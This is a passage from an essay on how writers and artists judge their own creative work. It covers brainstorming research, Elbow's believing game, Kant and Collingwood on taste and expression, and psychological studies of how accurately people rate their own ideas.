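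Supporters of deferred judgement often point out that people who have more ideas also have more good ones. In 1959, Sidney Parnes and Arnold Meadow reported a strong correlation between the number of ideas people had and the number that a rater judged both highly original and highly useful. In later experiments, too, the number of good ideas rose roughly in line with the total. But this would also happen if no idea led to another. If one idea in ten is good, whatever came before it, twenty ideas will contain two good ones on average and forty will contain four. A rise in the proportion of good ideas as people go on would be better evidence. When people list uses for a brick, their later answers do tend to be more original, but that may be because they run out of obvious ones.

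Groups should provide the best evidence of triggering, since each member hears everyone else's ideas. Osborn claimed that the average person can think up "twice as many ideas" in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test of this claim at Yale in 1958. They compared the ideas of real groups with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone. Contrary to Osborn's claim, the people working alone produced about twice as many ideas as the groups.

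Groups seem to produce fewer ideas mainly because their members have to wait their turn, which a poet writing alone does not. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a review of three decades of research, calls this waiting production blocking. The 1992 thesis also found that groups with less of it had significantly more ideas. In the Yale study, both the groups and the people working alone followed Osborn's rules, so the result is evidence against brainstorming aloud in a group, not against deferring judgement.

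### Choosing from the heap

Good ideas are of little use to someone who can't recognise them. Suppose a poet writes ten opening lines, one of them good, and picks one at random. Her chance of picking the good line is one in ten. If she writes twenty lines and two are good, her chance is still one in ten. She benefits from the extra lines only if she has some ability to tell good work from bad, as Writer A did and Writer B did not.

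Several researchers have tested whether people who produce more ideas also choose better ones. Putman and Paulus had people generate ideas either alone or in groups of three. Those who had worked alone then formed groups of three, and every group chose its five best ideas. The people who had worked alone produced more ideas and chose more original ones. In a similar experiment by Faure, each person picked five favourites and the group then chose three of those. Again the people who had worked alone produced more ideas, but the ones they chose were no better.

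Putman and Paulus also divided the average originality of the five chosen ideas by that of the five most original ideas available, and got ratios between .60 and .70. These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing what random picking would give. If the average idea scored 2 for originality and the best five averaged 3.2, picking at random would produce a ratio of about .63.

Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe ran a clearer test with 138 students at the University of Amsterdam. The students thought of ways to improve teaching in their psychology department, either in groups of three or alone in separate rooms. They then chose and ranked their four best ideas, and this time those who had worked alone also chose alone. A trained rater, who didn't know how the students had worked, scored each idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility. Using hypnosis to improve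 students' concentration counted as highly original, and teaching courses in smaller groups as highly unoriginal. The people working alone had more ideas, but the ones they selected were no better than those the groups selected, and neither set was better than ideas picked at random.

In further experiments by the same three researchers, people tended to choose feasible and desirable ideas over original ones, but they chose more original ideas when explicitly asked for creative ones. The students may therefore have been choosing sensibly, judging ideas by feasibility and desirability rather than originality.

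Suggestions for a psychology department are very different from poems, and an experienced poet may be much better at choosing lines than these students were at choosing policies. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that having more ideas to choose from leads to a better choice. Elbow would reply that freewriting is practice and that people judge better after months of it, which hour-long experiments can't test.

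### Believing as a way of testing

Elbow also has a method for the judging stage, the believing game, in which people try to believe every idea, especially unattractive ones, to find hidden virtues. It grew out of a rule he made for writing groups in the early 1970s that nobody should argue with a reader's response, and that the writer should just listen and try to see the text through that reader's eyes. *The Believing Game* (Elbow, 2008) contrasts this method with the doubting game, in which people are as sceptical as possible about every idea, especially attractive ones, to find hidden flaws. Elbow adds that people often can't see what is good even in their own ideas until they work at believing them.

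The poet can play both games with her third stanza. When she doubts it, she looks for repetition and slack wording. When she believes in it, she assumes the repetition is deliberate and asks what it might do, such as make the crossing feel slow. If it does nothing even on that reading, she has a better reason to cut it. The believing game might also help people who pass over original ideas because they look impractical, though Elbow supports it with arguments, not experiments.

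He has three main arguments. First, people need to take up another point of view to notice their own assumptions, and skill in criticism often just helps them fend that view off. Second, doubting exposes flaws in the arguments for a position, but a good position can have bad arguments. A poet who explains her stanza feebly may still have written a good one. Third, believing develops abilities that doubting does not, such as listening and entering into an unfamiliar text.

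Elbow calls doubting indispensable. He objects only to its monopoly on what people count as careful thinking, and points out that his own essay is an exercise in doubting. Because doubting can't prove a position wrong and believing can't prove one right, he says, people still have to judge, and trying to believe something doesn't commit anyone to accepting it.

By Elbow's reasoning, whichever game comes less naturally to a writer, believing or doubting, is the more useful one. He remarks that nobody could make him doubt the value of freewriting unless he tried to. A poet who has just finished a poem and loves it already believes in it, so she should try doubting it, while someone who hates everything she writes should probably start by believing.

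### What mindfulness teachers mean by "non-judgemental"

In mindfulness classes, many people now hear the advice to stop judging. Jon Kabat-Zinn, who brought meditation into American hospitals, defined mindfulness as paying attention on purpose, in the present moment and non-judgementally. Someone who notices an itch or an angry thought tries to observe it without calling it bad or scolding herself for having it. A poet bored by her third stanza could likewise notice the boredom without deciding that she is not a real poet, and the boredom would still be useful evidence about the stanza.

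Georges Dreyfus, a philosopher who trained as a Tibetan Buddhist monk, objected to this definition in *Is Mindfulness Present-Centred and Non-Judgmental?* (2011). The Pali word translated as mindfulness, *sati*, is related to memory, and in classical Buddhist accounts it involves keeping an object in mind rather than just watching whatever turns up. These accounts also connect it with telling wholesome states of mind from unwholesome ones, and the meditator has to evaluate them to encourage the first and give up the second. Suspending judgement may still be good advice for a beginner who reacts to every thought, but on Dreyfus's account it describes one stage of the training, not mindfulness as a whole.

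The disagreement is partly about which kind of judging people should stop. Kabat-Zinn mainly wants people to suspend self-condemnation and snap reactions, while Dreyfus defends something closer to what Elbow calls evaluating, so a poet can follow both.

### Postponing a verdict and refusing one

Schiller reviews ideas only after they have accumulated, Osborn waits until the next day, and Elbow edits after ten minutes of freewriting. All three postpone judgement, which is compatible with honesty because a poet who hasn't yet judged her poem can truthfully say so. But she can also delay so long that she is in effect refusing to judge. If she has sent the poem to four magazines and still tells her friends, two years later, that she is too close to it to have an opinion, they may reasonably doubt her, because sending it out implied that she thought it was worth an editor's time.

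Refusing to judge the work at all is different. Suppose the friend asks whether the poem is good and the poet answers, "There's no good or bad in poetry, I just express myself." If she says this to avoid admitting that she thinks the third stanza is weak, she is being insincere. If she has no opinion because she has taken care not to form one, she has failed at accuracy, and she raised the question herself by offering the poem as worth reading.

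People who defend expression without any verdict can fairly reply that much expression never raises the question of quality. Someone who writes in a private diary may want only to remember a day or to calm down. In a 1986 study of therapeutic writing, James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall had students write for fifteen minutes on four consecutive evenings, some about a traumatic experience and others about something trivial. Those who described both the facts of a trauma and their feelings about it made fewer visits to the health centre in the following months. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 such experiments found a small average benefit, a correlation of about .075. Researchers usually tell participants not to worry about grammar or spelling, and the benefit doesn't depend on anyone thinking the pages are well written.

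This reply works for the diary. Accuracy, in Williams's sense, doesn't require people to form a belief about everything, so a diarist who never asks whether her entries are any good hasn't lied or neglected a duty. She can still be dishonest about other things, for instance by writing that she has forgiven her sister when she hasn't. And if she later offers the diary to a publisher, she does have to consider its quality, even if she wrote it only for herself.

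## The case that judging is part of making

Schiller and Elbow assume that a writer can make something first and judge it afterwards. Kant thought that an imagination free of all judgement produces only nonsense, however rich it is. Collingwood went further and argued that judging a line is part of writing it, so somebody who isn't judging her lines isn't yet making a work of art.

### Taste and genius in Kant

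Kant defines genius as an inborn talent for making what no rule could teach anyone to make. Homer couldn't have taught anyone how he came by his ideas, because he didn't know. But nonsense can be original too, so an artist also needs taste, the ability to judge beauty, which he sharpens by practising on examples. Taste isn't enough either, because a poem can be pretty and elegant, with no faults of taste, and still be what Kant calls soulless.

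Kant says the artist uses taste to control the work while making it, trying one version after another until he finds a form that satisfies him. This process is slow and even painful. Taste "severely clips" the wings of genius, but it also puts the artist's many thoughts in order so that other people can follow them. If the two conflict and one has to give way, it should be genius. If the ferry poet loves her comparison of the boat to a loose tooth, but it confuses everything around it, Kant would have her cut the comparison.

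Kant is less strict a few pages earlier, where he lets a genius leave a fault in a work if removing it would weaken the idea, because too much care could spoil the ardour of the whole. But he reserves this privilege for geniuses, and he still calls the fault a fault. A poet who claims the privilege for her loose tooth has to decide that she is a genius, which is very hard to judge honestly.

Scholars disagree about whether taste is part of genius or an outside check on it, because Kant supports each view in a different passage. In one, he says that genius can only supply rich material, and that giving it form takes a trained talent. In the other, he says that genius consists in finding ideas and also the way to express them, which study cannot teach. In *A New Look at Kant's Genius*, Vidmar Jovanović points out problems with both views. If genius supplies only material, it is hard to see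 how it can give art its rules, as Kant says it does, since rules concern how to make something. If genius includes taste, it is hard to see why an inborn gift needs years of training, or how taste could overrule genius.

Vidmar Jovanović proposes that the gift includes a capacity to develop taste. On this view, anyone can study good poems and practise, but only a gifted poet can draw rules from them and turn those rules into something new. Clewis (2024), in *Genius, Thick and Thin*, concludes instead that Kant had two conceptions of genius from early on, and that keeping both left tensions in his theory. Clewis's reading seems more natural because it is odd to talk of sacrificing genius to taste if taste is part of genius.

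How far Kant disagrees with Schiller depends on whether taste is part of genius. If it is separate, a poet could let her imagination run first and apply taste afterwards, much as Schiller advised. If it is part of genius, she is already using taste when the right phrase comes to her. Either way, she hasn't made fine art until she has judged her work, since Kant calls judgement the indispensable condition of fine art.

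### Collingwood's argument

In *The Principles of Art* (1938), Collingwood says that any serious theory of art must explain how an artist can reject a line, try it several other ways, and then know that one of them will do. This is hard to explain on his own theory, because he denies that the artist has a plan to check the line against. A carpenter can measure a table against a drawing, but a poet with a feeling she can't identify learns what it is only by finding the words for it.

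Collingwood uses "express" more narrowly than most people, who would say that a poet has expressed her grief if she has put it into a poem, good or bad. For him, someone who says "I am angry" describes her anger, and someone who goes red betrays it, but neither has expressed it. To express it, a person must grasp this particular anger, which isn't quite like any other she has felt. He therefore warns poets against words like "dreadful", which name only the kind of feeling they have.

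His argument about judging has five steps:

1. An artist is trying to do something definite, which is to express a particular emotion.
2. To express an emotion is to become conscious of it.
3. Expressing an emotion and expressing it well are the same thing, so a bad work of art is a failed attempt at expression.
4. An artist works consciously. She knows what she is trying to do, even if she can't describe it, and so she knows whether she has succeeded, unless her consciousness is corrupt.
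5. Therefore, when she watches her work and decides at each moment whether it is succeeding, she is doing part of the work itself and not criticising it afterwards.

For Collingwood, success is a change in the artist's own awareness, so she should notice it as it happens. If it were an effect on readers, she would have to step back and check for it. Trying to remember a name is similar. You can't say what the name is, but you know it isn't Martin or Morris, and when Maurice comes to mind you recognise it at once. Collingwood thinks people who doubt his conclusion are picturing an incompetent art student, who paints blindly and waits for the master to tell him what he has done. He says such a student needs to learn how to watch himself painting more than how to paint.

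This kind of judging is narrow. The artist asks whether the line says what she is trying to say, and she can ignore how good the poem is or whether she has any talent. A freewriter who writes for ten minutes without stopping doesn't make even this judgement as she writes, and Collingwood would probably say that most of what she produces is only raw material. But if she later finds a phrase in it that makes her feeling clear, he has no reason to object to how she wrote it.

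The argument has weak points even in simple cases. *Feeling, Emotion, and Imagination*, a defence of Collingwood, discusses a dilemma raised by the philosopher John Dilworth. If an emotion stays the same when an artist expresses it, she has created nothing new and only learned something about herself. If it changes, she hasn't expressed the emotion she started with. The first half is less worrying, because finding the name you were looking for is an achievement even though you knew it all along. The second half is a problem for step 4, because feelings change more easily than names do. A poet may write a line she likes about her grief, and find a week later that her grief has come to resemble the line.

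Step 2 also needs more explanation than Collingwood gave it. He suggests that people become conscious of a feeling by attending to it. In *Imaginative Understanding, Affective Profiles, and the Expression of Emotion in Art*, Hopkins objects that attending to something isn't the same as understanding it. He thinks that people understand a feeling when they grasp its affective profile, the pattern in which it would change as other things changed. Fear, for example, grows as the threat comes closer and shrinks as the person gains confidence. Someone who feels jittery may be anxious or irritated, or may have drunk too much coffee, and she can grasp which pattern her feeling fits without having a word for it. Hopkins argues that art can help with this, but he doesn't defend Collingwood's claim that expression is what makes something art. Step 2 is believable in this weaker form, in which writing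 a poem is one way of coming to understand a feeling.

But a poet can understand her feeling without having put it into the poem. Collingwood has little room for this, because he thinks the real work of art is an experience in the imagination, which the words on the page help other people reconstruct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* calls this a fatal defect. If the work is the experience, two readers who experience it differently are responding to different works, so they can't really disagree. The poet and her friend could both be right about the third stanza, because each would be judging a different poem.

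The entry suggests that Collingwood could identify the work with the physical object and probably lose nothing substantial. But he would lose a lot in his account of self-assessment. The poet may know better than anyone whether she has become clear about how the crossing felt, but a stranger may be better placed to judge whether the words of the third stanza convey it.

### Failing without noticing

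If conscious artists know when a line has failed, Collingwood has to explain why there is so much bad art. He says that people sometimes begin to become aware of a feeling, take fright, and turn their attention to an easier one. He calls this a corrupt consciousness. His everyday example is a person who comes down to breakfast in a bad temper, won't admit it, and finds the whole family unbearably cross. This person is avoiding his own feeling, so he hasn't made an honest mistake. But he isn't lying to himself either, because he never came to know the truth he would have to hide.

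Suppose the poet mainly felt relief on the ferry at getting away from her mother, and this appals her, so she writes about the sadness of departures instead. Collingwood would call the poem bad because she has disowned the relief, which makes the sadness a sham even though she may have felt some of it. Whether relief is a shameful thing to feel wouldn't affect his verdict. It is also hard for her to notice the fault, because she would have to become aware of the relief to see that it is missing. Collingwood concludes that the same fault makes someone "a bad artist and a bad judge of his own art".

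He then makes a stranger claim, that such a person can't really think the work is good. To mistake bad art for good, she would need an idea of good art, and he thinks people get this idea only by being truthfully conscious of their own feelings. An insincere mind, so far as it is insincere, has no conception of sincerity, so she may call the poem good without having any idea of good art to judge it by.

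Collingwood says, however, that this corruption is partial and temporary, and that every artist struggles against it, mostly with success. A poet who fails today has succeeded on other days, and by remembering what that was like she can see that a line won't do. This is the most useful part of his account, but it undermines the claim that she can't think her bad poem good. If she remembers success, she has an idea of good art, and she can wrongly apply it to a bad poem. Collingwood could reply that she lacks the idea only for this poem, but people ordinarily call it a mistake when someone has the general idea and gets one case wrong.

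A poet's memory of past successes isn't a very reliable guide either. Collingwood says that successful expression brings a feeling of relief, but a poet can easily confuse this with relief at having finished. A beginner also has few successful poems to remember. Collingwood would point out that she has been expressing herself all her life, since he counts every utterance and gesture as a work of art, but remembering everyday remarks doesn't help her much in judging a poem.

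Collingwood thinks hardly any artist is conceited enough to be wholly taken in by her own show of confidence. She wonders whether her verdict was true until she sees from her audience's faces that they share it. *Collingwood and ‘Art Proper’* argues that this doesn't contradict his view of art as something imagined. A work can exist in the imagination, even though people need an audience and a public version of it to appreciate whether it is good or comes from a corrupt consciousness. This defence makes him consistent on this point, but it weakens step 4. If the artist needs other people to confirm that she has succeeded, she can't know it just by being conscious of what she is doing.

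### Hard cases

A man who loves his wife writes her an anniversary poem that compares her eyes to stars and rhymes "heart" with "apart" twice. He means every word. He seems to have expressed his love badly, which step 3 rules out. Collingwood would say that he has only described it. Stock phrases are left over from other people's expression, and by using them he names the kind of feeling he has without grasping his own. That explains what is wrong with the poem, but Collingwood also says that anyone who fails in this way has dodged or disguised the emotion, and this man may have done neither. He may know exactly how he feels, show it every time he waits up for her, and lack only an ear for verse. He may also never find out that the poem fails, because the words bring the feeling back whenever he reads them.

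A forger who paints in the style of a dead master raises a different problem, because he watches every brushstroke without trying to express anything. Collingwood doesn't object to borrowing, and he tells painters and writers to steal whatever they can use. He would call the forger a craftsman, because the forger knows from the start that he wants to fool a buyer and can check the picture against that aim. This is a fair reply, but in making it Collingwood would concede that people can judge as they work without expressing an emotion. The conclusion in step 5 may therefore hold for any skilled maker, including a carpenter, and it doesn't depend on his theory of expression. The forger may also judge his own work accurately while lying to the buyer about it.

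Good critics who can't write are harder for Collingwood to explain. Kant mentions a man named Camper, who described exactly how to make the best shoe but doubtless couldn't make one. A critic may likewise write a dull novel and know better than anyone how dull it is. Collingwood's best reply comes from his account of reading. He thinks that a reader who understands a poem is expressing her own emotion in the poet's words, and that the poet differs from her only in being able to find the words first. On this view, the critic can recognise the right words but can't find them himself. But if these are separate abilities, someone can judge well despite being bad at making.

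A novelist may work on a book for four years, see that it is bad, and publish it because she has spent the advance. If she only ever wanted the money, Collingwood can say that the book is a pot-boiler and that she never tried to express anything in it. If she did try, he can say that the corruption had passed by the time she reread it. That may well be true of some books, but it means that she was a bad judge of the book only while she was writing it. Even then, she may have known on most days that the chapter was going wrong but had no idea how to fix it.

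Finally, suppose that a poet with forty years of good work behind him thinks his last collection is his best, while nearly all his readers find it stiff. He has plenty of past successes to compare it with, so Collingwood's account of memory suggests that he should notice the stiffness. Collingwood could answer that even a good artist may lose the struggle against corruption, or that the readers are at fault, since nobody enjoys being made conscious of emotions they were unaware of. Either could be true, but if every misjudgement counts as a sign of corruption, calling the poet corrupt only means that he was wrong. A more ordinary explanation is that he is judging a new style by what success felt like in an old one.

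### If art isn't expression

Most philosophers of art since the Second World War have been sceptical of attempts to define art by a feature that all works share, and much modern art doesn't seem to express emotion at all. *Feeling, Emotion, and Imagination* tries to save Collingwood's theory by taking "emotion" to mean what any experience feels like, including having a thought, so that a conceptual work could be expressive too. This may rescue the definition, but it doesn't much help artists assess their own work. An artist who arranges objects in a gallery to make a point will want to know whether visitors understand it, and she can't learn that by getting clear about how the thought felt to her.

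One part of Collingwood's argument doesn't need a theory of art. If someone uses the same skill to make a thing and to judge it, a lack of that skill harms both the work and the judgement. Suppose that an ear for rhythm helps poets both to write good lines and to notice bad ones. A poet with a good ear writes a draft with ten clumsy lines and fixes the nine she notices, which leaves one. A poet with a poor ear writes a draft with twenty clumsy lines and fixes the four she notices, which leaves sixteen. Because each has fixed every clumsy line she noticed, both can honestly say that they don't see any more. Their self-assessments are the same, even though one poem is far worse than the other.

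When the skills of making and judging overlap, the worst work is the hardest for its maker to detect. The amount of overlap varies between arts. A pianist with stiff hands can hear every wrong note she plays, so she easily recognises her worst performances. A poet probably has more trouble, because writing a line is largely a matter of choosing words, and a poet who chooses badly may well judge those choices badly too. A language model that grades its own poem could have the same problem if a single gap in what it learned caused it both to write a flat stanza and to miss the flatness when grading.

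The remedy depends on whether the poet lacks the skill or has only failed to use it. If she was tired, she can put the poem away for a week, and she may see the fault as soon as she rereads it. If she has no ear for rhythm, waiting won't help, and she needs to train her ear or find a reader who can hear the fault. Training should help her both judge and write, since she can use whatever she learns to notice in a finished line when she writes the next one, as Collingwood's art student does when he learns to watch himself paint.

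The argument from overlapping skills predicts that weak writers will struggle to tell their good work from their bad, but it doesn't imply that they will overrate it. A poet who can't hear rhythm will miss her good lines as well as her bad ones, and she might cautiously give everything she writes a middling score. Whether weak writers tend to overrate or underrate their work depends on how highly they rate it when they can't see anything wrong with it, which psychologists can only find out by asking them.

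## How accurately people judge their own creative work

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people on logic, grammar and humour and asked them how well they had done. People tended to overrate themselves, and those with the lowest scores did so most. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack the skill to do well also lack the skill to see how badly they have done. If the effect holds for creative work, the poets who write the weakest poems will overrate them the most.

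### Do the weakest makers overrate themselves most?

Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, looked for the effect in two online studies of 425 and 317 adults, most of them university students. Participants thought of creative uses for ordinary objects such as a brick, a car tyre or a pen. Five or six raters scored each idea from 0 to 4, and each person's score was the average for their three best ideas. Before and after the task, participants also rated the creativity of their own ideas on sliders from 0 to 100, first in general and then compared with everyone else's.

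The researchers began with Kruger and Dunning's method. They ranked people by score, split them into quarters and compared each quarter's average self-rating with its average rank. The table gives the first study's results for one of the four questions, in which people rated, after finishing, how they had done compared with others. The ranks and self-ratings were calculated from the group sizes and errors in the paper.

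| Quarter, by raters' scores | Average standing out of 100 | Average self-rating | Error | Error if everybody had answered 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 13 | 37 | +24 | +30 |
| Second | 37 | 38 | +1 | +6 |
| Third | 61 | 46 | −15 | −18 |
| Highest | 87 | 49 | −38 | −44 |

The fourth column looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect, and all four questions gave the same pattern in both studies. The last column also looks like it, though it describes people with no insight at all, who all give the average answer of 43 whatever they have done. When everyone guesses near the middle, people at the bottom overrate themselves and people at the top underrate themselves. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other, so the method can produce an "unskilled and unaware" group from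 random numbers. If people also tend to think they are better than average, the error at the bottom grows and the error at the top shrinks, which makes it look even more as if the unskilled are especially bad at judging themselves.

Lebuda and colleagues therefore added two tests that regression to the mean affects less. The first, the Glejser test, fits a straight line that predicts self-ratings from scores, then checks whether lower scorers' self-ratings fall further from the line. They did in all eight comparisons, but only slightly. The correlations between a person's score and their distance from the line ran from about −.05 to −.13, and only one of the four questions gave a significant result in both studies. The second test checks whether the line gets steeper at higher scores, as it should if higher scorers judge themselves more accurately. It did in one of the eight comparisons,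 and the second study did not replicate that result. A larger sample might confirm the small effect in the first test, but the effect would make little practical difference.

These results count against the idea that the weakest makers are especially prone to overrate themselves. They don't refute the argument from overlapping skills, because that argument was about telling a good line from a bad one, and people in these studies rated their performance as a whole without having to pick out their better ideas. Lebuda and colleagues cite other research in which more creative people judged individual ideas more accurately, both their own and other people's.

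Age may matter more than skill in how accurately people judge their own work. Lebuda and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Urban and Urban, who gave a similar task to people from preschool to university and sorted them into three groups. About 27% did badly and overrated themselves, and most of them were preschoolers. Another 29% did badly and knew it. The remaining 44% did well and underrated themselves.

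The adults did not overrate themselves on average either. When they compared themselves with others, they put themselves a few points below the middle in both studies. The general question gave mixed results, but it is a poor measure of bias, because someone who rates their agreement with "I can come up with creative ideas" at 51 out of 100 isn't saying how they compare with other people.

### How closely self-ratings follow the work

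In Lebuda and colleagues' studies, the correlations between self-ratings and raters' scores ranged from .14 to .31, and were slightly higher for self-ratings made after the task than before it. The studies used only two or three objects, too few to measure anyone's creativity well, which lowers the correlations. Correcting for this would raise the highest from .31 to about .43, which would still leave most of the differences between people's self-ratings unexplained.

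Writing song lyrics is much more like writing the ferry poem than listing uses for a brick is. In *An Exploratory Analysis of Self, Other, and Computational Measures of Creativity* (2025), Schiavio, Kempf and colleagues had 63 people, 35 of them trained musicians, write words for two short tunes and rate the creativity of each lyric. Six experienced songwriters then rated all 126 lyrics. The writers' ratings correlated with the songwriters' at .13, which could easily be chance, although a study of this size can't rule out a true correlation of .30. Writers who enjoyed the tune more rated their own words as more creative, but the songwriters didn't rate those writers' words any higher. These writers seem to have given themselves some credit for the music, which one of the researchers had composed.

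Skurnik and Kenett (2026), in *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity*, asked 236 people to solve everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a friend who is behaving unethically at work. The participants rated some of their solutions for originality and others for usefulness. The study compared these self-ratings with scores from a language model trained on experts' ratings, whose scores correlate strongly with human ratings (about .8). Self-ratings of usefulness correlated with the model's scores at .26, but self-ratings of originality correlated at only .07, which is no better than chance.

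The same people judged how closely 190 pairs of words were related, which let the researchers map how each person's concepts connect. People with more densely connected maps tended to think their ideas were more original. The correlation was only .14, and those people's ideas did not score as more original in that study. Having densely connected concepts may make people's ideas feel original to them, but the evidence for this is weak.

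In a second study, 106 people did both the dilemmas and the task of finding uses for objects. Their self-ratings of originality on the two tasks correlated at .69, while their scored originality correlated at only about .2. People who thought highly of their ideas on one task tended to think highly of them on the other, whether or not they had done well on both. In the first study, people who rated some of their solutions as original also tended to rate their other solutions as useful. That correlation was .76, compared with .41 for the scores. Self-ratings seem to reflect how generous or strict people generally are with themselves, as well as the work itself.

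This habit makes all the correlations above hard to interpret, because they mainly compare people with one another. A poet deciding which of her poems to send out needs to tell her better poems from her worse ones. Suppose that a modest poet and a boastful one can each rank their own poems perfectly, but the modest one writes better poems and gives them lower scores. A researcher who compares the two poets' average scores will conclude that they mistake worse poems for better ones. Low correlations between people could therefore hide good judgement within each person. Skurnik and Kenett say that their five-point scale was too coarse for them to check this.

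One recent study did measure accuracy within each person, though it asked students to predict their performance rather than judge finished work. In *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* (2026), Sun, Xie and colleagues gave 32 students the names of ten objects, including a key, a vase and a helmet, and thirty seconds to rank them by how well they expected to do at inventing uses for each. The students then spent two minutes on each object. The researchers measured accuracy with gamma, which is the share of object pairs a student put in the right order minus the share put in the wrong order, leaving out ties.

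| What the ranking was compared with | Average gamma | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | .19 | about 59% |
| Variety of ideas | .14 | about 57% |
| Originality of ideas | −.12 | about 44% |

The first two results are better than chance, but the third is indistinguishable from it. So the students had some idea of which objects would give them plenty to say, but showed no sign of knowing which would lead them to something unusual. They ranked the objects only by how well they expected to do overall, so the study doesn't show how well they would have predicted originality if asked about it alone. Part of the gap may also be because originality is harder to score consistently than the number of ideas, and the sample of 32 students was small.

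### Ideas that come easily

Sun and colleagues suggest that the students relied on how readily uses came to mind. That is a sensible way to guess how many ideas will follow, but it can mislead people about how good those ideas are. In *Becoming Self-Aware of Feelings and Performance*, Puente-Díaz, Cavazos-Arroyo and Puerta-Sierra (2023) asked 280 business students for three ideas to improve mobile phones. The students then said how easily the ideas had come and rated each one for originality and effectiveness. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their ratings matched the feeling of ease at .74 and the ratings of two independent judges at .07, and ease was almost unrelated to the judges' ratings.

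People who are pleased with their ideas may also remember them as having come easily, so the .74 doesn't prove that ease caused the high ratings. It plausibly might, though, since people's early ideas tend to be less original. A phrase may come to a poet at once because she has read it before. Sun and colleagues cite research by Lucas and Nordgren on the "creative cliff illusion". People expect their creativity to drop during a session, perhaps because they mistake ideas that are harder to find for worse ones, but it often holds steady or rises. A poet who made this mistake would overrate her first thoughts and stop too early.

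Difficulty can even be a good sign. In the study of song lyrics, people without musical training who found the task harder wrote lyrics that the songwriters rated as slightly more creative. Among the trained musicians, difficulty made no reliable difference. A practised poet may well write a good stanza quickly because she has written many others, so she can't treat ease as a sign that the work is bad.

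Overrating an idea that came easily matters most if it leads someone to choose the wrong one. *Metacognitive Feelings as a Source of Information for the Creative Process* (Puente-Díaz, 2023) reviews several studies in which people generated ideas for marketing problems and then tried to pick their best. In the first, people who had found the task easier overrated their ideas more, compared with independent judges, and those who overrated more were worse at picking their best idea. Three further studies also found that ease went with overrating, but in one of them it also went with choosing better. In another, people who had found the task easier noticed more relevant strengths and weaknesses in their ideas, which helped them choose. The link between ease and overrating is therefore fairly well supported, but there is much less evidence that people go on to choose badly.

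The same review mentions a contrary finding. Sidi and colleagues asked people how many others would have had the same idea, and people guessed too high, so they underestimated how original they were. Puente-Díaz objects that a rare idea may also be useless, which is true but doesn't explain why people misjudged the rarity. It seems that people can overrate an idea's overall creativity while underrating its originality.

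### Beethoven and the circus

Students inventing uses for a brick have no reputation at stake and may never have tried the task before. People who have spent their lives on one art ought to judge their own work better, and some evidence suggests that at least one of them did.

Kozbelt (2007), in *A quantitative analysis of Beethoven as self-critic*, compared later opinion with Beethoven's explicit verdicts on 70 of his own compositions, taken from his letters and recorded conversations. Beethoven tended to praise the works that later writers cite more often, on three measures, and to criticise those they cite less. When he compared several masterpieces of the same kind, his preferences largely agreed with experts' ratings and with the number of recordings. His preferences within a genre also corresponded closely to a ranking by "listener-hours", the number of complete recordings multiplied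 by the length of the piece.

This is good evidence that Beethoven could tell his better works from his weaker ones, an ability that most of the student studies couldn't measure. It is weaker evidence about bias, since a letter calling a quartet good doesn't give it a numerical rating. Beethoven's verdicts may also have influenced the standard they are judged against, because critics and performers have long read his letters.

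Kozbelt also found that Beethoven was much more often right as he got older, and takes this as a sign that self-criticism improves with expertise. That is plausible, but Beethoven could also have been right more often without judging any better, if he mostly praised his later works and posterity admires nearly all of them. He is also only one composer, and nobody would have studied his judgements if he hadn't been great. His record suggests that accurate self-criticism is possible, but it doesn't show that experienced artists usually manage it.

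The results were less favourable in a study of living professionals. For *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016), Berg recruited 339 people from the circus industry: 177 who created acts, 120 who managed shows and 42 who did both. Creators sent in videos of their acts. All the participants, along with another 150 people from outside the circus, forecast how well various acts would do with an audience, and Berg compared the forecasts with what audiences thought.

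Creators overestimated how well their own videos would do, according to CU Management's account of the study, but they judged their peers' videos more accurately than managers did. Berg suggests, in a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, that managers and laypeople rely too heavily on conventional models of success. Creators spend more of their time thinking up alternatives, which may help them see how an unusual act could work.

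The result is hard to explain by a lack of skill, because the creators showed that skill when they judged other people's acts. Something about judging their own act interfered, as one would expect from Hume's requirement that a critic be free from prejudice. Part of the overestimate could also come from how the acts were chosen, if creators entered the ones they rated highest. Anyone who picks their favourite work, such as a poet choosing a poem to send out, is more likely to pick one they have overrated, even if their errors cancel out across everything they have made.

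Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) found that the best forecasters were the creator's peers, who had made acts of their own but not the one being judged. A poet should therefore probably show an unusual poem to another poet before an editor.

### Is harsher self-criticism more honest?

Someone who has read about the circus creators may decide to judge her own work more harshly. People who lie about their work usually do it to make the work look better, so a writer who calls her poem bad seems to have nothing to gain. Her harshness is some evidence that she is sincere, although she may be hoping that someone will disagree, or trying to criticize the poem before others do. But even a sincere judgement is no evidence that she has read the poem carefully.

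A writer who judges her poems too severely may still be good at telling the better ones from the worse, unless she is so severe that she gives them all the same verdict. Suppose a friend is helping her choose three of her ten poems for a magazine, and she tells him that all ten are worthless. As far as he knows, each poem has a three in ten chance of being among her best three, just as it did before she spoke. She may be sincere, and the poems may be poor, but he can't use her verdict to rank them, any more than he could if she had called all ten wonderful.

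Harsh scoring can also hide differences in quality that a writer can see. Suppose readers would score five poems 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The writer sees every difference between them but marks each poem down by five points, or to 0 if it would fall below that. Her scores are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the three weakest poems tie. If she marks each poem up by five points instead, with a maximum of 10, her scores are 7, 9, 10, 10 and 10, and the three best tie. A severe writer is therefore better able to choose which poem to send out, while an indulgent writer is better able to choose which to throw away.

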